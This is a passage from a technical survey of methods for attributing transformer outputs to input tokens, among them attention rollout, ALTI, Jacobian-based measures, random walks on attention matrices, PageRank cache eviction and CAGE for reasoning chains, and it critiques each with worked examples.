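Each head p has a fixed matrix Bᵖ, the product of its value and output matrices. It turns a token's state into the vector that the head would write if it read only that token. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the attention weights determine which tokens a head reads, while B determines what it takes from them. With these matrices, the layer update from the first section becomes

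h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + Σ_p Σ_j Aᵖ_ij Bᵖ h_j(l−1) + m_i(l),

where the sums run over heads p and tokens j, and m_i(l) is the output of the MLP. (The model also normalises each state before a head reads it. Holding the scale at its value from the run turns this into a constant factor.)

If one ignores the MLPs and holds the attention weights fixed, as in the path expansion from the first section, a single matrix converts the input vector of an earlier token s into its contribution to the final state of a target token t. For two layers with one head in each, it is

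J_ts = (A₁)_ts B₁ + (A₂)_ts B₂ + (A₂A₁)_ts B₂B₁.

The terms with a single B are direct reads, and the last term covers all chains of two reads through a token in between. With more heads, there is one term for every choice of head at each step. Every path therefore has a number, the product of its attention weights, and a matrix that determines how much of the source's content reaches the destination.

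Rollout keeps the attention weights but replaces every Bᵖ with the identity matrix divided by the number of heads. The sum over heads then becomes the average attention matrix Ā, each layer becomes I + Ā, and halving this gives rollout's matrix. Halving doesn't change the relative scores, since it multiplies every score in an L-layer model by 2^−L. Rollout's two strong assumptions, pure copying and equal shares, both come from this choice of B. If the heads wrote vectors a hundredth as long as these copies, for example, each layer would be I + 0.01Ā, and the shares would no longer be equal.

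A factor of 0.01 may be closer to the truth. *Pay Attention to What Matters* (Silva, de Domenico and colleagues, 2024) reports that the old state is typically about 100 times as long as the attention output that the model adds to it. With this factor and 28 layers, a route takes 0.28 attention steps on average, compared with 14 under rollout. Routes with exactly one attention step have 87% of the weight on routes that take any, so long chains would hardly matter.

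Vector length is a crude measure of importance, because a few very large components can make up much of a state's length while carrying little information about the input. When they do, the ratio of 100 exaggerates the role of the residual connection. But Silva and colleagues also found that assuming equal shares leads to wrong conclusions. They placed an instruction at the start of a prompt and varied the amount of text after it. As the text grew, rollout's score for the instruction rose, while the model became less likely to follow it. Their own score, which weights the old state and the attention output by their vector lengths, correlated positively with whether the model followed the instruction.

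### Heads that cancel each other

Suppose two heads each attend to token s with a weight of 0.5, and one transforms s into the vector v while the other transforms it into −v. The averaged attention weight is 0.5, but the combined contribution of s is 0.5v − 0.5v = 0. Measuring the length of each head's weighted vector separately misses this cancellation, because each has half the length of v. Detecting it requires adding the vectors before measuring the length.

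Cancellation within a layer seems to be mild in practice. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared the combined effect of all heads in a layer with what it would be if the heads wrote in unrelated directions, neither reinforcing nor cancelling one another. The combined effect was 3% to 17% smaller in four trained models. They also ranked source tokens with and without cancellation, and the two rankings correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. These are averages, so they don't rule out strong cancellation for a particular pair of tokens.

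They also don't cover cancellation between layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads delete information. These heads mostly attend to the current token and write something like the negative of what they read, which frees up space in the hidden state. A graph with non-negative weights counts such a deletion as additional influence.

### Changing a token changes who attends to it

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out any effect an early token has on a later one by changing the later token's weights. A head computes these weights by comparing a query vector from the later token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and both vectors depend on the current hidden states.

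Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a head can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. It can use the output in its values, so that the two heads together move information along a chain, or in its queries or keys, which changes its attention weights. Products of attention matrices correspond only to the chains of values. These chains played no significant role in the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied. Those models were more capable than one-layer models because heads in the first layer affected the attention weights of heads in the second.

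Their best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Kern" and later says "Anna" again. In layer 1, a head at "Kern" reads the word before it. In layer 2, a head at the second "Anna" attends to the token that came right after the first "Anna" and copies it, so the model predicts "Kern". The first "Anna" matters because it lets the layer 2 head find "Kern". If the first "Anna" were replaced with "Peter" but the attention weights were kept fixed, the head would still copy "Kern". If the weights were recomputed, as in the real model, it would probably attend elsewhere.

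Rollout happens to do better here than the exact expansion with fixed weights. The second "Anna" attends strongly to "Kern", which attends strongly to the first "Anna", so the product of the weights is high even if no content passes from the first "Anna" to the second. A high rollout score can therefore reflect a real influence while misrepresenting how it works.

Calculus shows how large the missing effect is in a single layer. Let v_s be the vector that a head would write if it read only token s, let o_t be what it actually writes to token t, and let k_t be the gradient of t's attention score for s with respect to the state of s. For an earlier token s, the derivative of o_t with respect to that state is

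A_ts B + A_ts (v_s − o_t) k_tᵀ.

The first term is the fixed-weight contribution. The second is the effect of changing the attention weights, which can be large when v_s differs a lot from the head's current output. Since both terms contain A_ts, a slight change to a token that receives little attention has little effect. Replacing the token is a larger change. If its attention score rises by 7, a weight of 0.001 becomes 0.52, and the attention weights from the original run don't show whether this would happen.

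### Measuring what the heads write

The simplest correction is to combine each weight with the length of the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replace the weight A_ij with ‖A_ij B h_j‖, the length of what the head writes from token j. They tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The model gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, although earlier work had found that changing those weights did not affect its predictions. This is because the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (Spearman correlation −0.69), so the heads add almost nothing from it to their output. Since a head's weights must sum to 1, putting them on the separator lets the head contribute little when no other token is useful.

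For ordinary words, the correction is smaller. Weight and vector length were nearly unrelated (correlation −0.06), and the length typically varied by about 22% around its average within a head. Rarer words had longer vectors (correlation 0.75), while the attention weights showed no such pattern. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also matched corresponding words more accurately using vector lengths than using weights. Raw attention therefore seems mainly to overstate the contribution of separators, punctuation and common words. If decoders' heavy attention to their first token works in the same way, it would distort every graph that uses raw weights, but the experiments on BERT can't establish that.

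Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also take direction into account. They write the output y_i of a layer's attention step, including the residual connection and normalisation, as a constant plus a sum of vectors T_i(j), one for each token j. Each vector already combines all heads, so opposite contributions cancel. The vector for token i itself includes its old state, which means that the share of the residual connection comes from the data. The edge weight depends on how close a token's vector is to the full output:

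c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(j)‖) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(k)‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the components. Ferrando and colleagues prefer it to ordinary length because squaring lets a few large components dominate. The resulting weights are non-negative and each row sums to 1, so they can replace attention weights in any graph method. Ferrando and colleagues multiply the matrices across layers, as in rollout, and call the result ALTI.

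This measure can assign no influence to a token that mostly opposes the final output. For example, if token 1 contributes the vector (4, 0) and token 2 contributes (−1, 1), the output is (3, 1), ignoring the constant. The output has a size of 4, and its distance is 2 from token 1's vector and 4 from token 2's. Token 1 therefore gets a weight of 1 and token 2 gets 0, although the output would be (4, 0) without token 2.

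To test ALTI, Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They also checked whether those tokens alone were enough to preserve the prediction. They used three encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on three sentiment datasets and the subject–verb agreement task. In every configuration, ALTI outperformed the gradient methods and the other attribution methods tested. The differences were small on short sentences and clear on long reviews. This is good evidence that better edge weights help in encoders, but the experiments did not include decoders.

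ALTI still leaves out the MLPs. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes them with Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how the output of the whole layer changes. Like ALTI, Value Zeroing was tested on encoders, where it did better than scores based on attention weights and their variants.

### Accurate edges can still give inaccurate chains

Suppose that 90% of token u's state comes from token s, and that 50% of the target's state comes from u. Multiplying these numbers gives s an indirect influence of 0.45 on the target. But the head that reads u may take only the part of u's state that did not come from s, and then the true influence through u is zero. The full expansion accounts for this through the matrix B₂B₁, which a single number per edge can't represent.

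Elhage and colleagues note that a head typically works with a tenth to a hundredth of the hidden state's dimensions, so two heads can easily keep information separate by writing to parts of the state that don't overlap. Better contribution measures therefore correct the edges but still assume that every component reads a representative sample of the hidden state. Kobayashi's lengths, ALTI and the alignment-based weights that Yuan and colleagues use for VTRACE all have this problem once a method chains them together.

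Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024) applies contribution measures to language models. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, describes the method as computing how much each head contributes to a token's state and combining these contributions into a graph of which states mattered for which updates. The usual alternative, path patching, swaps internal activations between two prompts that differ in one detail. Information flow routes need only one prompt, but they tend to produce larger graphs with more generic components. This is expected because a head that does the same work on every text still contributes a lot, whereas comparing two prompts removes whatever they have in common.

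Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use attention weights times their gradients as flow capacities, so the edges depend on the model's output. The chain rule suggests why this usually worked better than plain attention flow. The gradient of the output with respect to A_ij is g_i · B h_j, where g_i is the sensitivity of the output to the state of token i at that point. Multiplying by the weight gives g_i · (A_ij B h_j), which estimates how much the vector the head wrote changed the output. This estimate reflects the vector's length and direction, and whether later layers use it.

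However, the products can be negative, which capacities cannot be. In the example of two opposite heads, averaging the products gives zero, while removing the negative product before averaging leaves a positive capacity. Tracing a route through later layers and applying their capacities also double counts some effects, because g_i already includes everything that happens in those layers.

### A bound on the Jacobian is not an estimate of it

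The derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its input vectors form its Jacobian. The full Jacobian includes every part of the model, whereas J_ts above holds the attention weights fixed and leaves out the MLPs. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of a token as ‖vᵀJ‖, where J is the token's block of the Jacobian and v is a direction in the final state, such as the one that raises the score of a particular word. One backward pass gives the influence of every input token on one prediction. They note that attention-based scores, including rollout and flow, don't directly measure causal influence. However, the Jacobian describes only very small changes. It also gives a total without showing which tokens the influence passed through, and this is the main reason to want a graph.

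One might hope that theory connects the two, because rollout appears in a theorem about the Jacobian. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, prove that

‖∂y_n/∂x_i‖ ≤ K · R_ni,

where x_i is the input vector of token i, y_n is the final state of the last token, K is a constant and R is a product of one matrix per layer, each a weighted average of the attention matrix and the identity. For one choice of the normalisation constants, R is exactly rollout.

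But this only means that the derivative can't be larger than K times the rollout score. The proof repeatedly replaces the norm of a sum with the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product with the product of the norms. These steps discard the cancellation and the directions that make attention weights unreliable. In the two-layer example from the previous section, rollout gave tokens 1 and 2 scores of 0.25 and 0.27. With K = 4, the bounds are 1.00 and 1.08, so the true derivatives could be 0.9 and 0.1.

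The bound could still show that a token has little influence if K were small, but in the case that gives rollout, K contains a factor of 2 for every layer, even before accounting for the MLPs. With 28 layers, these factors multiply to about 268 million, so a token with a rollout score of one in a million could have a derivative of 268. The proof also treats attention weights as constants, so it doesn't bound the derivative of the real model.

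Ding and colleagues use the theorem to argue that averaging the final states of all tokens preserves early text better than using only the last token's state. Comparing two upper bounds can't prove this, but their experiments support averaging for retrieval. On the ArguAna dataset, for example, averaging scored 45.7 with Mistral-7B, while using only the last token's state scored 10.7.

### How far direct attention matches the Jacobian

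Maiorca and colleagues tested the connection empirically in October 2026. For each input token s, they computed its marginal attention,

(1/n) Σ_t Σ_p Aᵖ_ts ‖Bᵖh_s‖,

which adds up what all heads at all n positions write from s, in the sense of Kobayashi's lengths. They then compared it with the size of the Jacobian blocks that connect s to the outputs at all later positions. On 85 documents, the two rankings of tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B had an average Spearman correlation of 0.635. Leaving out the vector lengths and using plain attention weights lowered this to 0.534. Comparing scores from different documents gave only 0.022.

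These figures exclude the effect of position, which makes them more convincing than a simple correlation. Even so, a correlation of 0.635 accounts for only about 40% of the variation in ranks. It also concerns a token's total influence on everything after it, whereas someone auditing an answer wants to know which tokens affected that answer.

Marginal attention counts only direct reads. To justify leaving out chains of reads, Maiorca and colleagues expand the Jacobian into paths and argue that the terms with two or more reads are small. If the directions in which one head writes are random relative to those that the next head reads, the size of the product B₂B₁ is about √(d_head/d_model) times its general bound. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this factor is about 0.27.

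The paper describes its argument as heuristic and acknowledges that trained heads that work together are not randomly oriented. Those heads matter most for indirect influence. The argument also assumes that tokens receive roughly equal total attention, which the paper notes is impossible under a causal mask. Chains also far outnumber direct reads. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336 heads in 24 layers, which gives 54,096 pairs of heads in different layers, so small individual terms could still add up to a large total. A more direct test would be to add the two-step terms to marginal attention and check whether the correlation rises.

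The correlation is harder to interpret because a similar one appears for Mamba models, which process text without any attention. Jacobian influence measured in Mamba models had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with the average marginal attention of many other models on the same documents, only slightly below the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Some words apparently matter to any model that predicts text well, however it works internally. Attention scores can therefore correlate with Jacobian influence without showing how the information travelled.

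### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about this before rollout existed. In 2019, Jain and Wallace claimed that attention weights do not explain a text classifier's prediction, partly because they could construct very different weights that led to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that such weights prove little unless a trained model could produce them, and that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Ferrando and colleagues cite both papers as part of a line of research with contradictory conclusions. The two teams mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so they didn't address how to combine weights across layers.

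In a transformer, it is easy to find different attention weights that give the same output. Suppose a head attends to 200 tokens whose value vectors have 128 components. Keeping the head's output the same imposes 128 equations on any change to the weights, and keeping their sum at 1 imposes one more. That leaves at least 71 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Such a change would alter a graph built from the weights or from vector lengths, even though the model's output stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here too, since the model's queries and keys might never produce the alternative weights.

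Both sides can be right, because they make different claims. The weights are part of the computation, and a path with high weights shows where the model could have moved information. Showing that the output depended on that path requires changing something along it and checking whether the output changes.

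## Random walks on a single attention matrix

Rollout and related methods combine attention from several layers. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) looks for indirect influence within one matrix at a time. It treats the matrix as a Markov chain, a random walk whose next step depends only on the walker's current position. As in the first section, a walker at token i moves to token j with probability A_ij.

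Two common ways of reading an attention matrix each correspond to one step of this walk. Row i, which shows what token i attends to, is the walker's distribution after one step from i. The column sums, which people use to find the tokens that receive the most attention overall, are proportional to the distribution after one step from a token chosen uniformly at random. Erel and colleagues propose continuing the walk for more steps.

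### More than one step

Multi-bounce attention multiplies the starting distribution by the attention matrix A several times. To find the tokens that attend to token j, Erel and colleagues reverse the walk by dividing each column of A by its sum, so that each step moves from a token to one that attends to it.

The argument for taking extra steps comes from images, where each token is a small patch. Patches of the same object tend to attend to one another, so a random walk that enters such a group stays there for a while. Stray weights on unrelated patches lack this pattern, and further steps spread them out. A second step should therefore increase the weight on the object's patches and reduce the noise.

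The matrix's second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, measures how slowly the walk approaches its steady state. It moves closer to 1 when the walker stays within a group of tokens for a long time. In one head of the image model DINOv1, λ₂ was 0.44 for a photograph and 0.16 for random pixels. Erel and colleagues take a high λ₂ as a sign that a head carries useful structure, so they weight heads by λ₂ instead of averaging them equally.

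TokenRank is the stationary vector p of this walk, which gives each token one score for the whole matrix. A unique p that the walk reaches from any start exists if the walker can get from every token to every other and does not run in a fixed cycle. Attention matrices don't always meet these conditions, so Erel and colleagues borrow the correction from PageRank:

A′ = αA + (1 − α)U,

where every entry of U is 1/n for n tokens. With probability 1 − α, the walker ignores the attention weights and jumps to a random token. All entries of A′ are positive, which guarantees a single stationary vector.

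### Results on images

Erel and colleagues tested multi-bounce attention on segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object. They used 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories and FLUX-Schnell, an image generator that processes text and image tokens together. The walk starts at the word for the object, and its distribution over image tokens becomes the mask. Accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly, mIoU measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, and mAP measures how well the scores, with no cut-off applied, rank object pixels above background pixels.

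| Method | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward walk, 1 step | 73.96 | 54.65 | 82.64 |
| Forward walk, 2 steps | 83.73 | 69.58 | 93.68 |
| Forward walk, 3 steps | 82.93 | 68.81 | 94.01 |
| Reverse walk, 1 step | 80.55 | 64.02 | 87.20 |
| Reverse walk, 2 steps | 84.12 | 70.20 | 94.29 |
| Reverse walk, 2 steps, heads weighted equally | 84.00 | 70.02 | 94.28 |
| Reverse walk, 3 steps | 79.25 | 63.32 | 89.80 |
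| ConceptAttention (earlier method) | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

The second step helps a lot in both directions. The λ₂ weighting adds almost nothing. A third reverse step takes accuracy and mIoU below their values after one step, which Erel and colleagues attribute to the walk drifting towards hubs in the background. Their claim to the best results holds for accuracy and mAP, while ConceptAttention remains ahead on mIoU. (Rollout scored 73.54, 55.42 and 84.76 on the same benchmark, but with a different model, so the gap doesn't isolate the method.)

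The most informative test of TokenRank hides tokens from the model. Erel and colleagues tested several image classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet images. They blocked attention to the highest-scoring tokens in the first half of the layers and measured the area under the accuracy curve as they hid more tokens. A lower area means that the model relied more on the tokens ranked highest. Compared with column sums, TokenRank lowered the area from 0.27 to 0.26 for standard vision transformers, from 0.49 to 0.46 for CLIP, from 0.47 to 0.44 for DINOv1 and from 0.71 to 0.64 for DINOv2. Random order gave between 0.79 and 0.89. Most of the improvement over random order therefore comes from the first step of the walk, which gives the column sums, and the later steps add a little.

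This test left out the special classification token because it ranked first in almost every head, and hiding it damaged the models too much for a comparison.

Two other tests gave similarly modest gains. A simple classifier trained on TokenRank maps was 0.3 to 2 percentage points more accurate at recognising ten kinds of object than one trained on column sums. In an image-generation method that uses attention to find important regions, replacing column sums with TokenRank improved FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, from 52.48 to 50.14. However, the generator had a better score, 45.77, without any such guidance.

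### Under a causal mask, the first token absorbs the walk

The attention matrices in these experiments have no causal mask, so the walker can move in any direction. Erel and colleagues mention language only as a possible future application. In a decoder, the walker can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token, and once it reaches token 1 it cannot leave.

Take three tokens with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). From token 3, the walk develops as follows.

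| Steps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Token 3 attends more to token 2 than to token 1, but token 1 has more weight after two steps and nearly all of it after four. The stationary vector is (1, 0, 0). Every causal softmax matrix has the same limit, with all the weight on the first token, because each later token puts at least some weight on an earlier one. Without restarts, TokenRank would produce the same result for every head and prompt.

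Gladia Research Group's blog post *Attention sinks from the graph perspective* shows this drift in plots of successive powers of a causal matrix. It argues that the drift may help explain why trained models attend so heavily to their first tokens, but this is a claim about training, which powers of a fixed matrix can't establish.

The reverse walk has the same problem at the other end of the prompt. No other token attends to the last token, so once the columns are rescaled, a walk that reaches it stays there. The version that did best on segmentation would therefore drift to the end of the prompt in a language model.

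The λ₂ weighting also fails for causal matrices. The eigenvalues of a causal matrix are its diagonal entries, so λ₂ is the largest weight that any token after the first puts on itself. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens, token 2 splits its weight equally between token 1 and itself, so λ₂ is 0.5. A head that always attends to the preceding token, like the first half of an induction head, has a λ₂ of 0. The weighting would therefore keep the uniform head and discard the previous-token head, even though the previous-token head has the clearer function.

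### What restarts change

Restarts prevent the walk from ending on token 1, but the result then depends on how often the walker restarts and where. If u is the distribution of restart points, the stationary vector is

p = (1 − α) u (I − αA)⁻¹,

which is the resolvent from the first section with g = α. Erel and colleagues restart at a random token, which produces one ranking for the whole prompt. To estimate influence on a particular token, one would restart at that token. The table shows both versions for the three-token example, with scores for tokens 1, 2 and 3 in order.

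| Restart rate (1 − α) | Restart at a random token | Restart at token 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 |
| 15% | 0.79, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.62, 0.12, 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.51, 0.27, 0.22 | 0.20, 0.13, 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.36, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 |

When the walk restarts at token 3, the ranking of tokens 1 and 2 swaps at a restart rate of about 71%. The direct weights determine their order above that rate, and the walk's drift toward the first token determines it below. At 15%, a common restart rate for ranking web pages, the walker takes an average of 5.7 steps between restarts. On the web, a restart represents a reader who gets bored and opens a new page. An attention layer has no equivalent, so the restart rate needs another justification, such as a test against changes in the model's output.

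Restarts also make the scores depend on whether the residual connection is included. Erel and colleagues show that without restarts, replacing A with 0.5(I + A), as rollout does, leaves the stationary vector unchanged, because staying in place only delays the walker. PageRank on 0.5(I + A) with parameter α gives the same scores as PageRank on A with parameter α/(2 − α). For α = 0.85, the equivalent parameter on A is 0.74, so including the residual connection has the same effect as raising the restart rate from 15% to 26%.

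Leaving token 1 out of the ranking avoids having to choose a restart rate. As restarts become rarer, the other tokens' scores shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach the ratios of how often the walker visits each token before it reaches token 1. With random starting points, token 2 gets 1.6 times as many visits as token 3 in the example. However, this method counts a new visit each time a token attends to itself, and the walker can still reach earlier tokens from more starting points than later ones.

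### The network uses each matrix once

Using random walks on a single attention matrix to estimate indirect influence assumes that a second step on the same matrix is meaningful. Erel and colleagues state that attention itself implements only direct influence, and as the first section explained, powers of one matrix describe a model that runs the same layer repeatedly.

One possible defence of using powers of a single matrix A is that neighbouring layers may have similar attention matrices, in which case A² approximates the product of two successive layers' matrices. Gladia Research Group makes this assumption to connect powers of one matrix to a deep model. It may hold for some layers, but there's little reason to rely on it when the real matrices are available and multiplying them takes the same amount of computation.

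Random walks are slightly easier to justify for image generators. FLUX runs the same layers at every denoising step, and Erel and colleagues found that TokenRank maps stayed stable over 50 of these steps. Information that one patch picks up in one step can reach another patch in the next through the partly denoised image. This argument doesn't apply to text that a decoder has already processed, because the decoder reuses its layers for each new token but doesn't recompute the attention rows of earlier tokens.

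I think the more plausible reading, at least for segmentation, is smoothing.

A second step of the walk fills gaps and averages out noise, so the map can match an object's outline better than the model's own attention does, even if the model never computes such a map. The benchmark compares the mask with the picture, so a better mask is not evidence that information moved between tokens.

### PageRank for choosing which cached tokens to keep

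A ranking can still be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. In *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Kim and Park (2026) apply PageRank to language models to save memory. The cache of earlier tokens grows with the length of the text, and their method, PRKV, is used to choose which entries to delete.

PRKV builds a small graph from the most recent 64 or 128 tokens. When it compresses a long prompt, it adds one "landmark" token from each block of 64 earlier tokens. The walk restarts within this graph, with extra weight on the newest tokens. PRKV uses α = 0.85 but stops after three steps, so walks of exactly three steps make up 61% of the score and shorter walks make up the rest. It then multiplies each score by the length of the token's value vector, for much the same reason that Kobayashi and colleagues measured vector lengths. It keeps the first four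 tokens of the text whatever their scores.

A second version, PRKV-GLB, covers the whole cache. It links two tokens if the same recent tokens attend to both. The walk uses the matrix AᵀA with each row rescaled to sum to 1, where A holds the attention of the recent tokens. These links run in both directions, so no token absorbs the walk.

Kim and Park compared both versions of PRKV with five other methods on LongBench, a set of 16 tasks with long inputs. With 90% of the cache deleted, the better version came first on two of three models. It scored 36.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and 39.1 on Qwen3-8B, against 35.8 and 37.2 for Expected Attention, the strongest competitor on both. On Gemma-3-12B it scored 37.6, behind TOVA, a simpler method that scored 38.4.

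How much the walk itself contributes is less clear. Kim and Park tested the two parts of the score separately on Qwen3-8B, which scores 47.27 with its full cache.

| Score used | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Value length only | 48.53 | 35.17 |
| PageRank only, PRKV | 41.24 | 32.86 |
| PageRank only, PRKV-GLB | 45.02 | 35.93 |
| Both, PRKV | 48.92 | 37.59 |
| Both, PRKV-GLB | 48.81 | 39.09 |

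Value length alone nearly matches the full method when half the cache is deleted, and the walk helps only when memory is very limited. Changing α from 0.75 to 0.95, or the number of steps from 2 to 10, made little difference. The comparison doesn't show whether direct attention multiplied by value length would do just as well. Deleting half the cache raised the score above that of the full cache, so a good score doesn't mean the model's behaviour stayed the same.

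Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the walk. Kim and Park ran Llama-3.1-8B on essays by Paul Graham and scored recent tokens either by the attention they received from one token or by PageRank started from that attention. PageRank better predicted which tokens later text would attend to, and deleting its low-scoring tokens changed the model's output less than deleting those of the direct score. But the direct score uses a single row of the matrix, while PageRank uses many, so the improvement could come from averaging attention from more tokens, without any indirect influence. Comparing PageRank with the average attention from all recent tokens would help separate the effect of averaging from that of indirect influence.

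This comparison matters even more for PRKV-GLB. If its walk ran forever without restarts, its stationary vector would be proportional to the attention matrix's column sums, which are the total direct attention each token receives from the recent ones. Anything PRKV-GLB adds to direct attention must therefore come from the restarts and from stopping the walk early.

### Building the series into a model

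Roffo (2026), in *Infinite Self-Attention*, changes the model instead of analysing an existing one. His image models replace the softmax with a simpler rule that sets negative attention scores to zero and divides the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They then add up the outputs of successive layers, with weight γ for the first, γ² for the second and so on. Ignoring the other parts of the network, this gives

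γA₁X + γ²A₂A₁X + γ³A₃A₂A₁X + ...,

where X holds the input vectors. The matrices appear in the order in which the model applies them, so the impossible products from the first section don't arise. The sum matches the resolvent series (also called the Neumann series) only if all layers share one matrix, as Roffo notes, and only in the limit of infinitely many layers.

Roffo interprets the resolvent as a walk that can stop at any step, so each entry is the expected number of visits to one token when the walk starts at another. This interpretation requires every row of γA to sum to at most 1, which his scaling doesn't guarantee. For example, if one row spreads all of the matrix's weight evenly over 196 image patches, that row sums to 14 before it is multiplied by γ.

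A faster version approximates the leading eigenvector of the attention matrix, which very long walks would approach. Its weights had an average Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the true eigenvector over 512 samples. But it gives every token in a head the same weights, so they can't show that a source token influences one token more than another.

The fast version reached 84.7% accuracy on ImageNet with four layers, and the full version reached 85.1%. Roffo compares these results with 81.5% for a standard vision transformer and attributes the gain purely to the architecture. The abstract describes that baseline as a four-layer model, but the results table gives the same figure for ViT-B/16, a deeper model that needs 17.6 billion operations per image, compared with 59 billion for the new four-layer models. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from summing over longer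 paths.

Roffo also hid image patches in order of the attention they received, using 24-layer models. The classifier's confidence fell much faster in the new models, which scored 72% to 76%, than in the standard one, which scored 43% (a higher score means a steeper fall). Attention in the new models is apparently a better guide to what they rely on. However, those models learned their weights with the new rule. Applying the same series to the softmax weights of an existing language model would describe a computation that the model was never trained to perform.

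## Summing all paths through generated reasoning: CAGE and VTRACE

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, much of the prompt's influence can pass through the words it has already written (the text channel). For example, a word problem might describe 4 boxes of 12 apples, from which someone removes 8. The model writes "4 × 12 = 48", then "48 − 8 = 40", then "The answer is 40". By the last line, 40 is already in the text, so changing the 12 in the prompt while leaving the working unchanged would hardly affect the answer. A method that scores only direct links from prompt to answer therefore gives the 12 a score near zero, even though the model needed it to get to 40.

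That score describes the last step correctly, since the model only had to copy a number from the line above, but it is misleading about which parts of the prompt the result depends on.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on Qwen3-8B, using a task in which the model has to find several items in a long text. They scored tokens with AttnLRP, which passes a prediction's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each operation. As the reasoning got longer, the share of the attribution that fell on reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned before answering. Because the ranking excluded generated tokens, this drop means that the relevant prompt tokens ranked lower relative to other prompt tokens.

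### How CAGE adds up the paths

Walker and Ewetz call their method CAGE, for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It starts from a base attribution, which can be any method that scores each earlier token's influence on one generated token. The usual way to explain a longer output, which they call row attribution, is to discard the scores on generated tokens and add up the rest across the output tokens. CAGE keeps the scores on generated tokens and uses them as edges in a graph.

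It collects the scores in a table T, where row i shows how much each earlier token affected generated token i. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

A_ij = max(T_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(T_ik, 0).

With zero rows for the prompt, A is strictly lower triangular, so CAGE can add up walks of every length without a discount:

Y = A + A² + A³ + ... = A(I − A)⁻¹.

Row t of Y holds the total influence of every earlier token on token t.

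The prompt scores in such a row always sum to 1. This is clearly true for the first generated token, which has only prompt tokens before it. For a later token t, suppose that it is true of all generated tokens before t. Splitting off the last edge of each walk gives Y = A + AY, so the prompt scores of t sum to

Σ_j A_tj + Σ_i A_ti × 1,

where j runs over prompt tokens and i over earlier generated tokens. Together these are all the entries of row t, which sum to 1. The scores on generated tokens have a simple meaning too: Y_ti is the probability that a random walk back from t passes through i.

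Walker and Ewetz also print a formula for a single output token t:

a = A_t + Σ_i A_ti A_i,

where A_t and A_i are rows of A. As printed, this is row t of A + A², so it covers only routes with at most one token in between, while the matrix formula covers all of them. The difference appears once there are three generated tokens. In the four-token example from the first section, add a token 5 that depends entirely on token 4. The printed formula gives the two prompt tokens scores of 0.1 and 0.3, because it leaves out the routes that pass through both token 3 and token 4. The matrix formula gives 0.58 and 0.42. So the printed formula ranks the prompt tokens in the wrong order, and its scores sum to 0.4 instead of 1.

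A small fix is to go through the generated tokens from latest to earliest and multiply row i by the score token i has accumulated so far, instead of by the original A_ti. By then, this score includes every route from i to t through the tokens after i. Walker and Ewetz probably meant this, since they describe the calculation as iterative.

CAGE explains an output of several tokens by adding up their rows. If a later output token depends on an earlier one, the earlier token's sources count more than once. This matters for an example in which a model copied facts 2, 3 and 5 from its prompt, and Walker and Ewetz used CAGE to explain the copies of facts 3 and 5. CAGE gave some credit to fact 2, which neither copy contains, and more credit to fact 3 than to fact 5. They take this as a sign that the model keeps track of the facts it has used to avoid repeating them. But if each copied sentence has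 a positive score for the ones after it, for whatever reason, the formula also pushes the scores toward this pattern.

### Tests of CAGE

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. To save time, they used sentences instead of tokens as nodes. They tried five base attributions:

- Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how far the log-probability of the generated text falls.
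- Context length probing (CLP) makes the same replacement but measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens.
- ReAGent fills the gap with text that another language model predicts.
- Integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients on the way from a neutral input to the real one.
- Attention × IG multiplies the IG scores by attention weights.

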